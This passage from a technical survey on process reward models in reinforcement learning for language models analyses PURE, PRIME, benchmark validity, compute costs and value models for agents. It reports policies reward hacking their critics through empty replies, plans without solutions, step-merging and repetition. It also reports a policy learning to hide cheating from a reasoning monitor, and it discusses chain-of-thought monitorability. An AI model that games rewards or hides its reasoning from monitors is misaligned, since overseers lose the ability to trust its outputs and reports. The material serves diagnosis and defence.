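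PURE's critic did well in best-of-N selection. It also scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a point above the best PRM in the original study, and 65.3 on PRMBench, third among open PRMs. Yet training on its summed scores collapsed at step 25, and even with the minimum rule the policy eventually exploited it. One warning visible in advance was its score on the redundancy part of PRMBench, which Song and colleagues measured at only 49.2.

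Tests on existing solutions miss flaws that the policy seldom triggers. Suppose a policy gives an empty reply once in a thousand attempts and the critic overrates it. A group of eight contains such a reply less than 1% of the time, so the flaw lowers best-of-8 accuracy by less than one percentage point. In reinforcement learning, however, each empty reply receives a high reward, which makes the policy more likely to produce another. After enough updates, the policy may produce mostly empty replies.

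The link between benchmark scores and gains from training is better studied for general reward models, which score whole responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores were a good guide for best-of-N selection. For training with algorithms such as PPO, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good results, because the training setup also mattered. The paper therefore recommends adopting the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model rather than simply downloading the model.

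*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 between the rankings from three benchmarks and the results of PPO, with the highest for its own benchmark. All three values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for a ranking of six models, and with so few models none is clearly different from zero. In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also warn that benchmark accuracy may not match performance in search or reinforcement learning, and they recommend evaluating a reward model in the way it will be used. For a critic used in training, that means a short trial run with the intended credit rule, checked against a verifier.

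### Steps that read well but are wrong

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how PRMs respond to changes in a solution's style alone and to changes in its logic. They altered ProcessBench solutions and compared the scores before and after from two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Skywork and one from Qwen.

Rewording a solution or changing its verbosity moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, which agrees with the earlier finding that explicit reward models are robust to paraphrasing. Changes to the logic had mixed effects. Pairing a solution with an unrelated question typically lowered the Skywork model's score by about 0.8 but hardly changed the Qwen model's. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning reduced the Qwen model's score to the minimum for some solutions but left it almost unchanged for many others. The Skywork model's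 penalties were weaker overall.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning, but their results are more mixed, since each model caught one kind of corruption fairly often. The Qwen model failed on mismatched questions because it was built to find the first wrong step, and the steps of a solution to a different problem can all be valid. A developer could cover that gap by separately checking whether the solution addresses the question.

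They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems using only a PRM's reward. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute 43% of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts. Training against the Skywork model produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training against the Qwen model produced text so short that it contained little that could be wrong. The critics gave near-perfect scores to solutions that were almost all wrong, which is strong evidence against them. The low accuracy alone is not, because AIME problems are far too hard for a policy of this size.

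### Planning without solving

Cheng and colleagues saw the same kinds of behaviour in PURE and traced them to three mechanisms. In the first case, the policy described how to solve a problem without solving it. Asked to compute a sum of trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply, when to convert cotangents to tangents and how to combine the results, but it gave no numerical value.

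A sentence such as "use a multiple-angle identity" is hard to get wrong, so a PRM trained on correctness scores it higher than a line of calculation, which is often wrong. Summed credit therefore favours plans over calculations. The minimum rule removed this incentive. Cheng and colleagues add that exploiting a pattern is not always harmful, because habits such as checking and backtracking can also earn high scores, and they improve reasoning.

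### One giant step

PURE's PRM treats every blank line as the end of a step. In one version of the algorithm, the policy stopped writing blank lines, so the PRM scored the entire solution as a single step. In the published example, the policy has to find the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It places the corners so that one of the equal sides has length 32, and gets $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30. When the whole solution is one step, a step-level critic has no advantage over an outcome reward model.

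The cause was the baseline. This version subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step from every step of a solution. If the transformed step rewards of an $n$-step solution add up to $S$ and the baseline is $b$, the first step receives

$$S - n\,b$$

Suppose every solution in the group has a total of 0.8 and all but the one being scored have eight steps, so that $b = 0.1$. The scored solution then gets a credit of 0 if it has eight steps, −0.8 if it has sixteen, and +0.7 if it has one, even though its total from the PRM is the same in all three cases.

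Cheng and colleagues describe this baseline as biased against solutions with many steps. According to the formula, this is true only when the other solutions' average reward is positive. If every solution's total reward were −0.8, the sixteen-step solution would get +0.8 and the one-step solution −0.7, so training would favor writing more steps. PRIME's baseline has the same structure but counts tokens instead of steps. PURE's final version subtracts a baseline that does not grow with the number of steps, and it averages over the maximum allowed length instead of each solution's own length.

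### Empty and irrelevant replies

The irrelevant replies that ended PURE's PRM-only runs were phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", and sometimes the policy wrote nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step depends only on the problem and the text so far. "Thank you" contains no mathematical error, and the PRM's input doesn't show whether the reply ends there or a sound solution follows.

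Cheng and colleagues call this outcome inevitable with the present architecture. Withholding all process reward from replies without a final answer would block the crudest form, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The policy could still output an arbitrary answer after a few safe sentences.

### A collapse within five updates

Training can still fail when a verifier checks answers against known ones. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with both the PRM and the verifier but doubled the weight of the process reward. Accuracy rose until step 365, then dropped sharply along with both rewards.

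In the logs up to step 360, incorrect solutions were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, which did no visible harm. At step 361, solutions that the verifier had marked correct began to hit the length limit and repeat themselves heavily. Each still earned the full reward because the verifier compares only the answers. With one gradient update per step, the policy collapsed about five updates after the first such solutions appeared.

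Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions a reward of 0, identifying them with a repetition score that compares all suffixes of a text to find long matching passages. This barely helped, because the policy switched to repeating the same content in different words, which the score does not detect.

They conclude that the repetitive "correct" solutions caused the collapse. The timing supports this, but it was observed in one run, and the failed remedy leaves room for doubt. Repetition among correct solutions was the earliest warning, but it might have been a symptom of an instability with another cause, such as the doubled process reward.

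### Signs to watch during training

The most informative test compares the critic's average score with verified accuracy on problems the critic does not influence. If both rise, the critic is probably helping. If the score rises while accuracy falls, the policy is exploiting a flaw in the critic, which the other measures help locate.

| Sign | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Critic's score rises while verified accuracy falls | An exploited critic or credit rule |
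| Number of steps climbs | Summed scores that pay for every extra step |
| Number of steps falls to one, with length unchanged or rising | A baseline that charges for each step, or a policy that avoids the step separator |
| Length falls towards zero | A critic that scores fragments highly |
| Length rises without a gain in accuracy | Padding, or a length incentive in the baseline |
| More correct solutions reach the length limit | A verifier that accepts solutions with degenerate text |
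| Repetition appears in correct solutions | The same, often shortly before a collapse |

Length, truncation and repetition should be plotted separately for correct and incorrect solutions. In the run that collapsed, incorrect solutions had been long and repetitive all along, so a single average would have hidden when correct solutions became long and repetitive too.

These curves also need an automatic alarm. With PURE's checkpoints 50 steps apart, the last one before the trouble at step 361 would be from step 350, and a person who checked the logs once an hour might well miss the five updates in between. Verified accuracy can also be slow to show a problem. If a tenth of the problems in a batch of 64 have known answers, each update checks only about six, and a ten-point fall can't be distinguished from noise until many batches have passed. A fixed set of 200 held-out problems gives a standard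 error of about 3.5 points at 50% accuracy.

A warning sign of reward hacking remains useful as an alarm if it is kept out of the reward. When PURE's repetition score was added to the reward as a penalty, the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the score could not measure. Liu and colleagues describe a similar result from a study in which a second model monitored the policy's reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdict became part of the training objective, the policy could learn to hide the cheating.

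### Remedies and the evidence for them

In PURE's combined runs, which used the PRM along with known answers for a tenth of the problems, training was as stable as with a verifier alone and did not fail late as the PRM-only runs did. Cheng and colleagues suggest a share of around 10% as a practical solution. They tried no other nonzero share with the PRM, so the experiments don't show how small it could be. The run that collapsed at step 365 used the same mixture with a heavier process reward, so the balance between the two rewards also matters.

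A little algebra suggests why the protection is limited. Let $h$ be the process reward for an empty reply, $m$ the average process reward for a genuine attempt, $p$ the policy's success rate and $q$ the share of problems with known answers. If the verifier pays 1 for a right answer, the empty reply still earns more on average whenever

$$h - m > q\,p$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, empty replies earn more reward than other replies if the critic scores them just over 0.05 higher. Known answers for a tenth of the problems may therefore keep a policy from drifting towards empty replies even when those replies would earn more reward.

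As the policy changes, it writes text unlike the critic's training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* explains that the number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with length, so the critic increasingly has to extrapolate. Retraining the critic on the policy's recent solutions counters this, as the PRIME experiments showed, and would teach an implicit PRM that "Thank you" fails. A PRM trained on human labels needs new labels, which are harder to get during a run. PURE's PRM stayed frozen, and Cheng and colleagues leave retraining it to future work.

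The minimum, clip and delta rules guard against padding by bounding the total credit a reply can earn, but in PURE the minimum rule only delayed failure. A bound doesn't help when the critic gives a worthless reply the highest possible score.

**Process reward only for correct answers.** Posterior-GRPO, a method for code generation, pays for good reasoning only if the program also runs correctly. A simple version of the reward is

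$$R = r_o\,(1 + \alpha s)$$

where $r_o$ is the verifier's 0 or 1, $s$ is the process score and $\alpha$ its weight. An empty reply now earns nothing, however highly the critic rates it. The price is that the critic no longer distinguishes the steps of failed solutions, which is where step scores could add most.

The critic also still influences training on correct solutions. Suppose all eight solutions in a group are correct, four with a process score of 0.90 and four with 0.92. GRPO's normalisation turns this difference into advantages of −1 and +1, so on easy problems the policy trains entirely on differences in the critic's scores. Posterior-GRPO and similar methods thus prevent the worst failures but can still reward padding in correct solutions.

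Liu and colleagues' results for a related method, PAPO, suggest modest expectations. In mathematics, training on PRM scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse. Multiplying the outcome reward by the PRM's score, which also gives wrong answers no reward, brought only marginal and inconsistent gains over the outcome reward alone. PAPO instead computes outcome and process advantages separately, comparing process scores only among correct solutions, and adds them.

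A language model that reads the complete reply before scoring its steps can detect that "Thank you" does not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues proposed such generative PRMs as a remedy but did not test them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes BiPRM, a design that needs less computation. It adds a second pass from the end of the solution to the beginning, so that later steps can inform the scores of earlier ones.

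The evidence for generative judges comes mostly from using them to select among sampled solutions. In comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected, a judge that wrote out its reasoning raised best-of-32 accuracy on 500 MATH problems from about 39% to 44.6% with one policy and from about 80% to 87% with another. The judge and the scalar critic used the same base model. Better selection doesn't prove that a policy trained against the judge won't learn to exploit it. CAPO's judge also reads whole solutions, and a large step penalty still led to padding.

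**Training on harder errors.** *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a game in which a generator turns correct steps into wrong ones that the PRM is likely to accept, and the PRM learns to reject them. The method targets plausible mistakes, so it would not obviously help with an empty reply, which contains no corrupted step to find.

Using several critics at once makes reward hacking harder, because the policy has to find text that all of them overrate. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, this reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it. It should work best when the critics have different weaknesses, as the Skywork and Qwen models did on corrupted solutions.

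### Telling the critic, the credit rule and the verifier apart

Three faults can make the reward rise while the policy gets worse, and fixing one may not fix the others. To tell them apart, a developer can save some of the highest-reward solutions from just after reward and performance diverge, along with each step's score and credit and the verifier's result.

| Fault | Typical finding in the saved solutions | Check without retraining | Example from PURE |
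|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable critic | High scores for wrong, empty or irrelevant steps | Ask a person or a judge that reads the whole solution to rescore the steps | "Thank you" replies |
| Bad credit rule | Defensible step scores, but more credit for the worse solution | Recompute the credit from the same scores with another rule or baseline | Plans without solutions, and one giant step |
| Faulty verifier | A full outcome reward for a wrong or degenerate solution | Check the verdicts by hand or with a second program | Repetitive "correct" solutions |

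The baseline caused PURE's policy to remove its blank lines, so better labels would not have stopped it. Changing the baseline would not have lowered the score for "Thank you". Neither better labels nor a different baseline would have corrected a verifier that gives full reward to thousands of tokens of repetition.

Whether the PRM is at fault when a model plans without solving depends on what the PRM's labels were meant to measure. Here they were meant to measure correctness, and a plan can be correct, so the high scores were defensible and the fault lay in summing them. If the labels had been meant to measure progress, the high scores would have been errors, because restating a plan for the fifth time does not raise the chance of success.

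Verifiers also mark correct solutions wrong. While building ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that in under 1% of solutions, mostly to olympiad problems, the annotators saw no error although the final answer did not match the reference. If such mismatches are common in a training set, a good critic will give high scores to many solutions marked wrong, and the logs will resemble reward hacking. Reading twenty or thirty of the disagreements is usually enough to find out whether the critic or the verifier is wrong.

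## Choosing a critic for a given training run

Five properties of a training run narrow the choice of critic. In order of importance, they are whether a reliable verifier exists, how often the policy succeeds, how long its solutions are, whether it can resume from an intermediate point, and how much extra compute the developer has.

With a reliable verifier, an outcome reward with a group baseline is the standard that other designs have to beat. It doesn't require keeping a critic in memory, and in several comparisons, including the replication of PRIME and the tests of clip and delta, adding a critic gained only about a point. If there is no verifier, the critic supplies the reward, and developers can expect the policy to exploit it eventually. PURE's combined runs showed that known answers are worth using even when they cover only a tenth of the problems.

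The success rate determines how much the policy can learn from a verifier. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of four solutions contains both right and wrong answers with probability $1-p^4-(1-p)^4$. With one group for each of 256 problems, that gives about 224 useful groups at a success rate of 50%, 47 at 5% and only 5 at 0.5%. A value model is little help at 0.5%, because it learns to predict almost zero everywhere. The developer first has to raise the success rate, for instance with easier problems, worked examples or partial rewards. Step scores from human labels or a large judge don't depend on the policy's successes, so they can still distinguish between failed solutions.

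The noise in uniform credit grows with the length of the text, and agents produce the longest texts. Zhang puts agent runs at 10 to over 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and cites one software-repair setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In such runs, a turn is a more natural unit of credit than a token. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a form of generalized advantage estimation that applies the decay factor $\lambda$ once per turn instead of once per token. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward 50 turns away keeps about 8% of its weight.

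### Resuming from an intermediate point

Sampled continuations and resets both require the policy to restart from the middle of a solution. For a written derivation, the developer can feed the prefix back to the model, but the recomputed internal state can differ slightly from the original. Zhang cites Matteson (2026), who found that this difference adds noise to token credit, and recommends repeating nominally identical restarts to measure the noise.

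An agent's text is not enough to restart its run. If the agent has edited files, the developer must restore those too, usually from a snapshot of the machine. A snapshot can't undo a sent message or bring back a web page that has since changed. When the developer can't restore everything the run depends on, they have to rely on a learned critic or on comparisons between complete runs.

Zhang also proves that logs of text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to determine even whether an action's credit is positive or negative. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half of its runs, and every run succeeds. The logs would look the same whether the restart prevented failure in the runs that had it or would have caused failure in the others.

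The proof only applies when the agent's choice depends on something missing from the log, such as a screenshot that the logging software dropped. If the log contains everything the agent read, the choice between two actions at the same point depends only on random sampling, and comparing their average outcomes gives the right credit. Outcome rewards therefore remain valid on average in a partly hidden environment, but a critic trained on incomplete logs may not.

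### What each design adds to a training step

We can compare compute requirements by counting forward passes, where one pass means running a model once over one solution. Generating the solution counts as 1, recomputing its log-probabilities as 1, and a training update as 3, because the update includes a forward pass and a gradient computation that takes about twice as much compute. A run with a group baseline therefore takes 5 passes per solution. For the table, we assume critics the same size as the policy, four solutions per problem and ten equal steps per solution, and we leave out the compute needed to reread prefixes.

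| Design | Extra models in memory | Extra work per solution | Total computation, group baseline = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group baseline | None | None | 1.0 |
| Frozen explicit PRM | One frozen | One pass | 1.2 |
| Frozen implicit PRM | Two frozen | Two passes | 1.4 |
| Implicit PRM with retraining | One trained, one frozen | Two passes and an update | 2.0 |
| Value model | One trained | One pass and an update | 1.8 |
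| Judge that writes a critique as long as the solution | One frozen | One pass and the critique | 1.4 |
| Reset of one failed solution per problem, with four continuations | None | Half a solution, generated and trained on | 1.5 |
| Eight continuations after every step | None | 80 continuations | 8.2 |

The size of the critic can change these figures substantially. A judge with ten times as many parameters as the policy would raise the total from 1.4 to 5. By contrast, *Odysseus* (2026), which trains a model to play video games over more than 100 turns, replaces the usual value model with a small image network that makes one prediction per turn. The paper states that a token-level value model nearly doubles memory and computation, consistent with the 1.8 in the table.

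Computation also predicts training time poorly. By this count PRIME should double the computation per step, but it added only 28% to the measured time. Models generate text one token at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently, whereas a critic processes all the tokens of a finished solution in parallel. Sampled continuations consist entirely of generation, so their disadvantage is probably even larger in time than in computation.

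A critic's memory use depends mainly on whether it is trained. In a common mixed-precision setup, a frozen model takes 2 bytes per parameter and a trained one takes about 16, because the optimizer keeps extra copies and running averages. A critic with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 14 GB if frozen and about 112 GB if trained. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses one frozen model as both reward model and value model in PPO, which cut peak memory by 27% and step time by 19%, with comparable reward scores. These savings may not carry over to reasoning, because a run with a verifier has no reward model to share and a frozen value model becomes outdated as the policy changes.

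### One batch with and without continuations

For a batch of 256 problems with four samples each, the policy generates 1,024 solutions. If each solution has ten steps and the algorithm samples eight continuations after every step, the policy generates another 81,920 continuations.

These continuations are shorter than full solutions. As in the earlier labelling example, the 80 continuations for each solution contain as much text as 36 full solutions, so the continuations for the whole batch contain as much as 36,864. At 2,000 tokens per full solution, adding the continuations increases the batch from about 2 million tokens to 76 million.

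For the same total computation, the developer could instead train with a group baseline on about 33 solutions per problem. At a success rate of 5%, this would raise the number of useful groups from 47 to 209. A method based on continuations should therefore have to beat a run with these larger groups, not one with four solutions per problem.

Sampling from fewer points makes the comparison closer. Four continuations from each of two randomly chosen points in a solution add roughly four solutions' worth of text. This brings the total to about 1.8, the same as for a value model. The estimates are unbiased but cover only two points in each solution, while a value model gives a less reliable estimate at every token.

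### What large training runs have used

DeepSeek made the best-known decision against PRMs early in developing the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind several well-known papers, lists three reasons for dropping PRMs: fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned process reward leads to reward hacking and needs its own retraining pipeline.

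Those reasons date from January 2025, and some are weaker now. In agent tasks, each turn can serve as a step, and value models and implicit PRMs can score every token without dividing the text into steps. Automatic labels for mathematics have improved, as the Qwen team's filtered PRM showed. Reward hacking is still a problem, since PURE's policy exploited its critic even with the minimum rule.

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 both used GRPO with a verifier, while ByteDance's VAPO used a value model. For long agent tasks, several 2026 reports used PPO with a value model. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) argues that group baselines are poorly suited to these tasks. The coding model's software often splits one session into several training samples, for instance when it compresses the history or hands work to a sub-agent. The samples share an outcome but start from different prefixes, so it is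 unclear which ones to group together. A value model gives each token its own baseline, so the samples don't need to be grouped. Combined with added rewards, it also lets the developer penalize a faulty tool call without penalizing the whole session.

The report also argues that the value model can use information hidden from the policy, such as test outcomes and final rewards. A value model can safely read the hidden tests, because they exist before the policy acts. But if it reads the final reward of the run it is judging, it can predict that reward exactly, and every advantage $R - V$ becomes zero. Final rewards are therefore safe only as training targets.

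*T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, guards against a milder form of the same leak. At each training step, it updates the value model first, but the policy update uses the value model's predictions from before its own update. Otherwise the baseline would already contain some information about the outcomes being judged. *T1* also trains the value model for one pass through 15,000 tasks before the run with graded rewards, but starts it from scratch in the run with binary rewards. It sets $\lambda$ to 1, so the value model serves only as a baseline.

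Such a warm-up does not guarantee stability. *EasyPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 200 generated programming problems, with a 30-step warm-up and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The reward collapsed repeatedly when both the policy and the value model trained on solutions that had hit the limit. Removing those solutions from both updates raised the reward among finished solutions, but soon almost none finished, presumably because nothing discouraged the policy from hitting the limit. Removing them only from the policy's update worked best, although the reward still dropped near step 160.

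*Odysseus* provides evidence that adding step rewards to a group method is not enough on long tasks. GRPO and another method without a value model failed to make consistent progress in the game, whether they used outcome rewards or step rewards. PPO with the small turn-level value model succeeded. However, the game gives frequent rewards, which makes values much easier to learn than in a task with one reward at the end.

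### Proofs and other work without a checkable answer

If the policy writes its proofs in Lean, a program can serve as the verifier. For proofs in ordinary prose, a judge that reads the reasoning may be the only source of reward. DeepSeek used such a judge for DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025.

Suppose the policy writes a valid proof with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of valid proofs and a share $f$ of invalid ones. The judge's average reward is $tp + f(1-p)$, and training follows its gradient:

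$$\nabla\big[tp + f(1-p)\big] = (t-f)\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla t + (1-p)\,\nabla f$$

The term with $\nabla p$ makes valid proofs more common. If the judge's mistakes were unrelated to anything the policy could change, this would be the only term, and the mistakes would just slow training. With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, progress would be 80% as fast as with a perfect judge. The term with $\nabla t$ favours valid proofs that the judge readily accepts, which is mostly harmless. The last term makes invalid proofs more likely to be accepted by the judge, and its weight is largest when $p$ is small.

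An accepted proof is also less likely to be valid when the problem is hard. With the same judge, half of the accepted proofs are valid when $p = 0.1$, but only 8% are when $p = 0.01$. A stricter judge that accepts 60% of valid proofs and 1% of invalid ones raises these figures to 87% and 38%. A developer should therefore prefer a judge that rejects many valid proofs to one that accepts many invalid ones, and should start with problems that the policy can often prove.

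The value of $f$ before training is a weak predictor of its value afterwards. Experts can read a sample of the proofs the judge has recently accepted and estimate the share that are valid. A sample of 100 gives a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If this share falls while the judge accepts more proofs, the policy is probably learning to write invalid proofs that the judge accepts. The judge's comments on individual steps can also help assign credit within a proof, but they are prone to the same errors as its verdicts, so they don't provide an independent check.

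### Whether to score the reasoning text at all

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning. One guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. If the reward depends on that text, the policy may learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer shows people what the policy is doing.

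This conflicts with a real case for rewarding sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites studies that found inconsistencies and factual errors in chains of thought, and argues that rewards should discourage shortcuts and encourage faithful intermediate steps. The original safety argument for process supervision was similar. Both sides want reasoning that people can trust, but they disagree about whether to grade the chain of thought as part of the model's work or treat it as evidence of how the model did the work. Training on the chain of thought can make it weaker evidence.

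Direct evidence of harm from small amounts of such grading is limited. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had read the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, but warned that the tests could miss rare changes, such as a model no longer mentioning something it had mentioned in one run out of a thousand. The affected grader scored about 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs, so the incident is weak evidence about the effects of a PRM that scores every step of every solution.

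Reinforcement learning has mixed effects on a related measure, models' ability to follow instructions about the form of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that no frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. In one small open model, this ability fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that reinforcement learning can also increase this ability, and they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

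If the model writes private reasoning followed by a separate solution, a developer can avoid much of the conflict by having the critic score only the steps of the solution. A judge of proofs can likewise read only the finished proof. The separation is incomplete because training on visible outputs can also change the reasoning behind them, as Redwood Research notes.

The choice also depends on how the critic enters the update. A value model with $\lambda = 1$ takes the reasoning as input but only supplies a baseline, so on average it cannot reward one way of writing over another, whereas an implicit PRM that adds token rewards can. This favours a value model when people will rely on the reasoning for monitoring. Scoring the steps is easier to defend for a small mathematics model whose visible derivation is its only output, since there may be no private reasoning to protect.

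Rewards for the form of the reasoning raise a milder version of the same issue. DeepSeek-R1's training included a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, this reward made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

### A small mathematics run with a verifier

Suppose a developer has a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, 8,000 problems with known answers, and solutions of about 1,000 tokens. The policy succeeds 40% of the time. With 256 problems and four samples each, about 216 groups contain both right and wrong answers, so the verifier already provides plenty of information.

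This run should start with RLOO or GRPO, without a critic. The solutions are short enough for uniform credit to work reasonably well, and the results will provide a baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

If progress stalls, an implicit PRM with retraining is a sensible candidate because it needs no new labels. A fair comparison gives the runs with and without this critic the same amount of time, since a critic that does better only at equal numbers of steps saves no time. If each step takes 28% longer with the critic, the plain run should get 307 steps for every 240 with it. Both runs should be repeated with several random seeds.

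Sampling continuations throughout training would take too much compute here, but sampling them for a test is practical. Eight continuations after every step of 50 solutions contain as much text as 1,800 full solutions, which is less than two ordinary batches. The developer can compare the critic's scores with the continuations' success rates before starting a long run. A PRM trained on step labels would make more sense if only a few hundred of the problems had known answers, since it could then provide rewards for the rest.

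### A long agent task with few successes

Suppose a coding agent takes 50 turns and 100,000 tokens per task, and passes the hidden tests at the end 5% of the time. A batch of 64 tasks with eight runs each then contains about 26 successes, and all eight runs fail on about 42 of the tasks.

Before adding a critic, the developer should include easier tasks and, if the tests allow it, reward the share of tests passed, so that two failed runs can receive different rewards. The developer should also log how often runs pass every test, because the policy might learn to pass only the easy ones.

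The run is long enough to justify a value model. It should train on final rewards before the policy changes, and then make its credit decisions by turn. A thousand warm-up runs at a 5% success rate contain only about 50 successes, and a model that always predicts 0.05 has a squared error of just 0.0475. Explained variance, which *T1* tracks, exposes such a model:

$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

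The value model's explained variance is 0 for any constant prediction and 1 for a perfect one. If it stays near 0 on new tasks, the value model is adding memory and computation without reducing the noise, and the developer should collect more successful attempts before relying on the model.

For each run in the batch, eight continuations after each of its 50 turns would contain as much text as 196 complete runs. With snapshots of the machine, the developer can instead return to one turn in each of a few failed runs and generate eight continuations from there, which adds about as much text as four complete runs each time. The best candidates are runs that passed most of the tests, because their early turns were probably sound. If the task uses live websites or other services that a snapshot can't restore, this method won't work, and the main alternative to the value model is implicit rewards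 for whole turns, as in iStar. The developer can train these on rankings of runs by tests passed, even when few runs succeed completely.

Simple rules can penalize malformed tool calls and edits that break previously passing tests. These rules apply to actions and their results, so the agent's private reasoning can stay out of the reward.
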